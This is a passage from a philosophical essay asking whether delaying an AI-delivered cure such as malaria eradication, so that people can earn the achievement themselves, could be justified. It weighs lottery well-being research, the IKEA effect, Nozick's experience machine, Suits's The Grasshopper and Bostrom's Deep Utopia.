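Scanlon does allow some harm for the sake of many small benefits. He accepts that a society may build new television towers knowing that some workers will probably get hurt, as long as it takes reasonable precautions. Waiting for a human cure is different from building a tower, though a defender might compare the two. The builders try to prevent accidents but cannot prevent them all. People who turned down a working cure could prevent all the deaths and would be choosing not to.

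### What happens to people who win the lottery

A defender could also argue that unearned good fortune benefits people less than it seems to. The best evidence comes from Sweden, where Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw for *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*. The 3,362 respondents, 69% of those contacted, had won about $277 million in total.

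People who buy lottery tickets may differ from people who don't, so the researchers compared players with each other, within groups where chance alone had decided who won how much. The invitation letter did not mention lotteries, so that winners would not give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers published their analysis plan before they saw any survey data, which stopped them from choosing whichever method gave the most interesting result.

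Life satisfaction rose by 0.037 standard deviations for every $100,000 a player won, or about 0.07 of a point on the survey's scale from 0 to 10. The increase showed no sign of fading over time. Happiness rose by 0.016 standard deviations and mental health by 0.013, both too little to distinguish from no effect. Winners were more satisfied mainly with their finances, which seems to explain most of the rise in overall satisfaction.

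These effects are small, but they do not fit the objection. If a windfall is pleasant but makes a life a worse story, winners should feel better but judge their lives less favourably. In the Swedish survey, winners' judgements of their lives improved more than their feelings did. Lindqvist and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that winners mostly do not squander the money and that they cut back on work only modestly.

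One of their comparisons looks more promising for the defender. They converted each prize into a yearly income, so that $100,000 became about $6,000 a year for 20 years, and compared its effect with the usual link between income and well-being. The two were about the same size for life satisfaction, but for happiness the effect of lottery money was only about a third as large. That gap could arise even if earned money makes people no happier than unearned money, because income also goes with health, education and temperament, and cheerfulness may help people earn more.

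The study is also an imperfect comparison with an AI rescue. It has no group that earned the same amount by its own efforts, so it cannot measure what earning adds. Most of the players were already comfortable, with average earnings of about $35,000 a year, and money is a poor stand-in for a child's recovery. They had also chosen to play. Cash grants to poor households, which the researchers mention briefly, are a closer match, and these raised well-being in the short run in Kenya and Malawi, though not in Ecuador. And if narrative value makes a life better without the person noticing, as some philosophers think, no survey could detect it.

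Laboratory experiments show that people value things more when they have earned them. In 1994 George Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff found that people valued a mug more highly if they had won it by doing well at a task than if they had got it by chance. In *The IKEA Effect* (2012), Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely asked people to assemble plain storage boxes and then bid for them. The builders offered 78 cents on average, while people who had only inspected a ready-assembled box offered 48.

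This supports step 5, since it suggests that many people would enjoy a cure more if they had helped to find it. It does little to support step 6, because a person can prefer a box she built herself and still not want to go without a bed until she has learned to make one.

### Nozick's machines

Robert Nozick's experience machine is probably the defender's best reply to anyone who thinks that only felt experience matters. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experiences they like, so that someone floating in a tank could believe she was writing a great novel. He thinks most people would not plug in for life, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. So two lives that feel alike can differ in value, and how a hardship ends might matter even to people whose days would feel equally good either way.

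Some philosophers suspect that this reaction is partly a preference for whatever life people already have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking people to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine. Close to half chose to stay in it. Still, roughly half would have given up a familiar life for a real one, which is hard to explain if experience is all that matters.

However, when the system in (c) wipes out the mosquitoes, the child really recovers from malaria and grows up to have real friends. On Nozick's own view of what matters, this cure is far better than a machine that only made her parents believe she had recovered.

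Nozick goes on to imagine a "transformation machine", which turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be, and then a "result machine", which produces in the real world whatever result a person would have produced. The result machine is much closer to an AI rescue. He thinks a life spent using it would still lack something, because people want "to live (an active verb) ourselves, in contact with reality". This is a good argument against letting a machine do everything. A parent who let one raise her children, hold her conversations and write her letters would have missed her life, even if the children turned out well. But the argument depends on how much of a life the machine takes over, and a malaria cure takes over very little while letting people who would have died at two live their own lives.

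The defender may answer that narrative value is part of how well a life goes, so step 6 does not set a story against anyone's welfare. That is a fair correction to how the choice is usually described, but it makes the wait harder to justify. If it is good for people to work towards something and succeed, a child who dies of malaria loses that along with all the other good things in life. The defender would have to weigh millions of lives cut short before they could have that good against somewhat more narrative value in the lives of the people who ended the disease.

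### What people would do afterwards

Yudkowsky wants people to be rescued from suffering quickly and the work then to be finished. In *Amputation of Destiny*, he argues that preventing suffering cannot give life a lasting meaning, and asks what happens to people who live for it when they run out of victims. He also doubts that games can replace it as a source of meaning. The Culture has incredibly complicated games, but he thinks they have no lasting consequences and are not part of anyone's life story.

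The philosopher Bernard Suits's *The Grasshopper* (1978) is a dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer, for example, wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules against carrying it there because those rules make golf possible. Suits then imagines a utopia in which machines supply everything anyone could want and scientists have no questions left. He argues that people there would have nothing left to do but play games, and that game-playing is therefore the ideal of existence.

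Two of his characters find this hard to accept. John Striver wants to build a house, although excellent houses are free. William Seeker wants to solve a scientific problem whose answer is already on file, so he avoids looking it up. By Suits's definition, both men are playing games. Near the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines people like them convincing themselves that houses built by people are worth more than houses made by computers, and that solved problems need solving again. They persuade others, start to describe the computers as enemies of humanity, and finally pass a law against using them. This imagined society adopts something very like step 6, and Suits presents it as a delusion.

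Bostrom takes up the same problem in *Deep Utopia*, and he is more hopeful than Yudkowsky about purposes that people make for themselves. Someone can adopt a goal that includes doing something without help, as climbers do, and a machine cannot achieve that goal for her. Other purposes come from other people. If a man wants his daughter to sing at his funeral, a better singer cannot take her place. Traditions and promises create many tasks of this kind.

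Chosen purposes have lasting consequences, which answers part of Yudkowsky's complaint. People don't need to have children, learn the violin or start a theatre company, but each can occupy a person for decades and go badly wrong. These pursuits also leave room for achievement, which requires competence and a difficult result but not an emergency. Chosen difficulty therefore probably provides most of what people value in hard work as well as necessary difficulty does.

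Once malaria is gone, a doctor who has spent her life treating it may well miss knowing that somebody would have suffered without her, and learning the violin will not bring that back. An AI could leave a few diseases for human doctors to cure, but then the patients would be ill for the doctors' benefit, and a doctor who knew this could hardly feel that she was helping them. The law against computers in *The Grasshopper* has the same defect, because it would make Striver's house necessary again only by leaving someone without a house they could have had.
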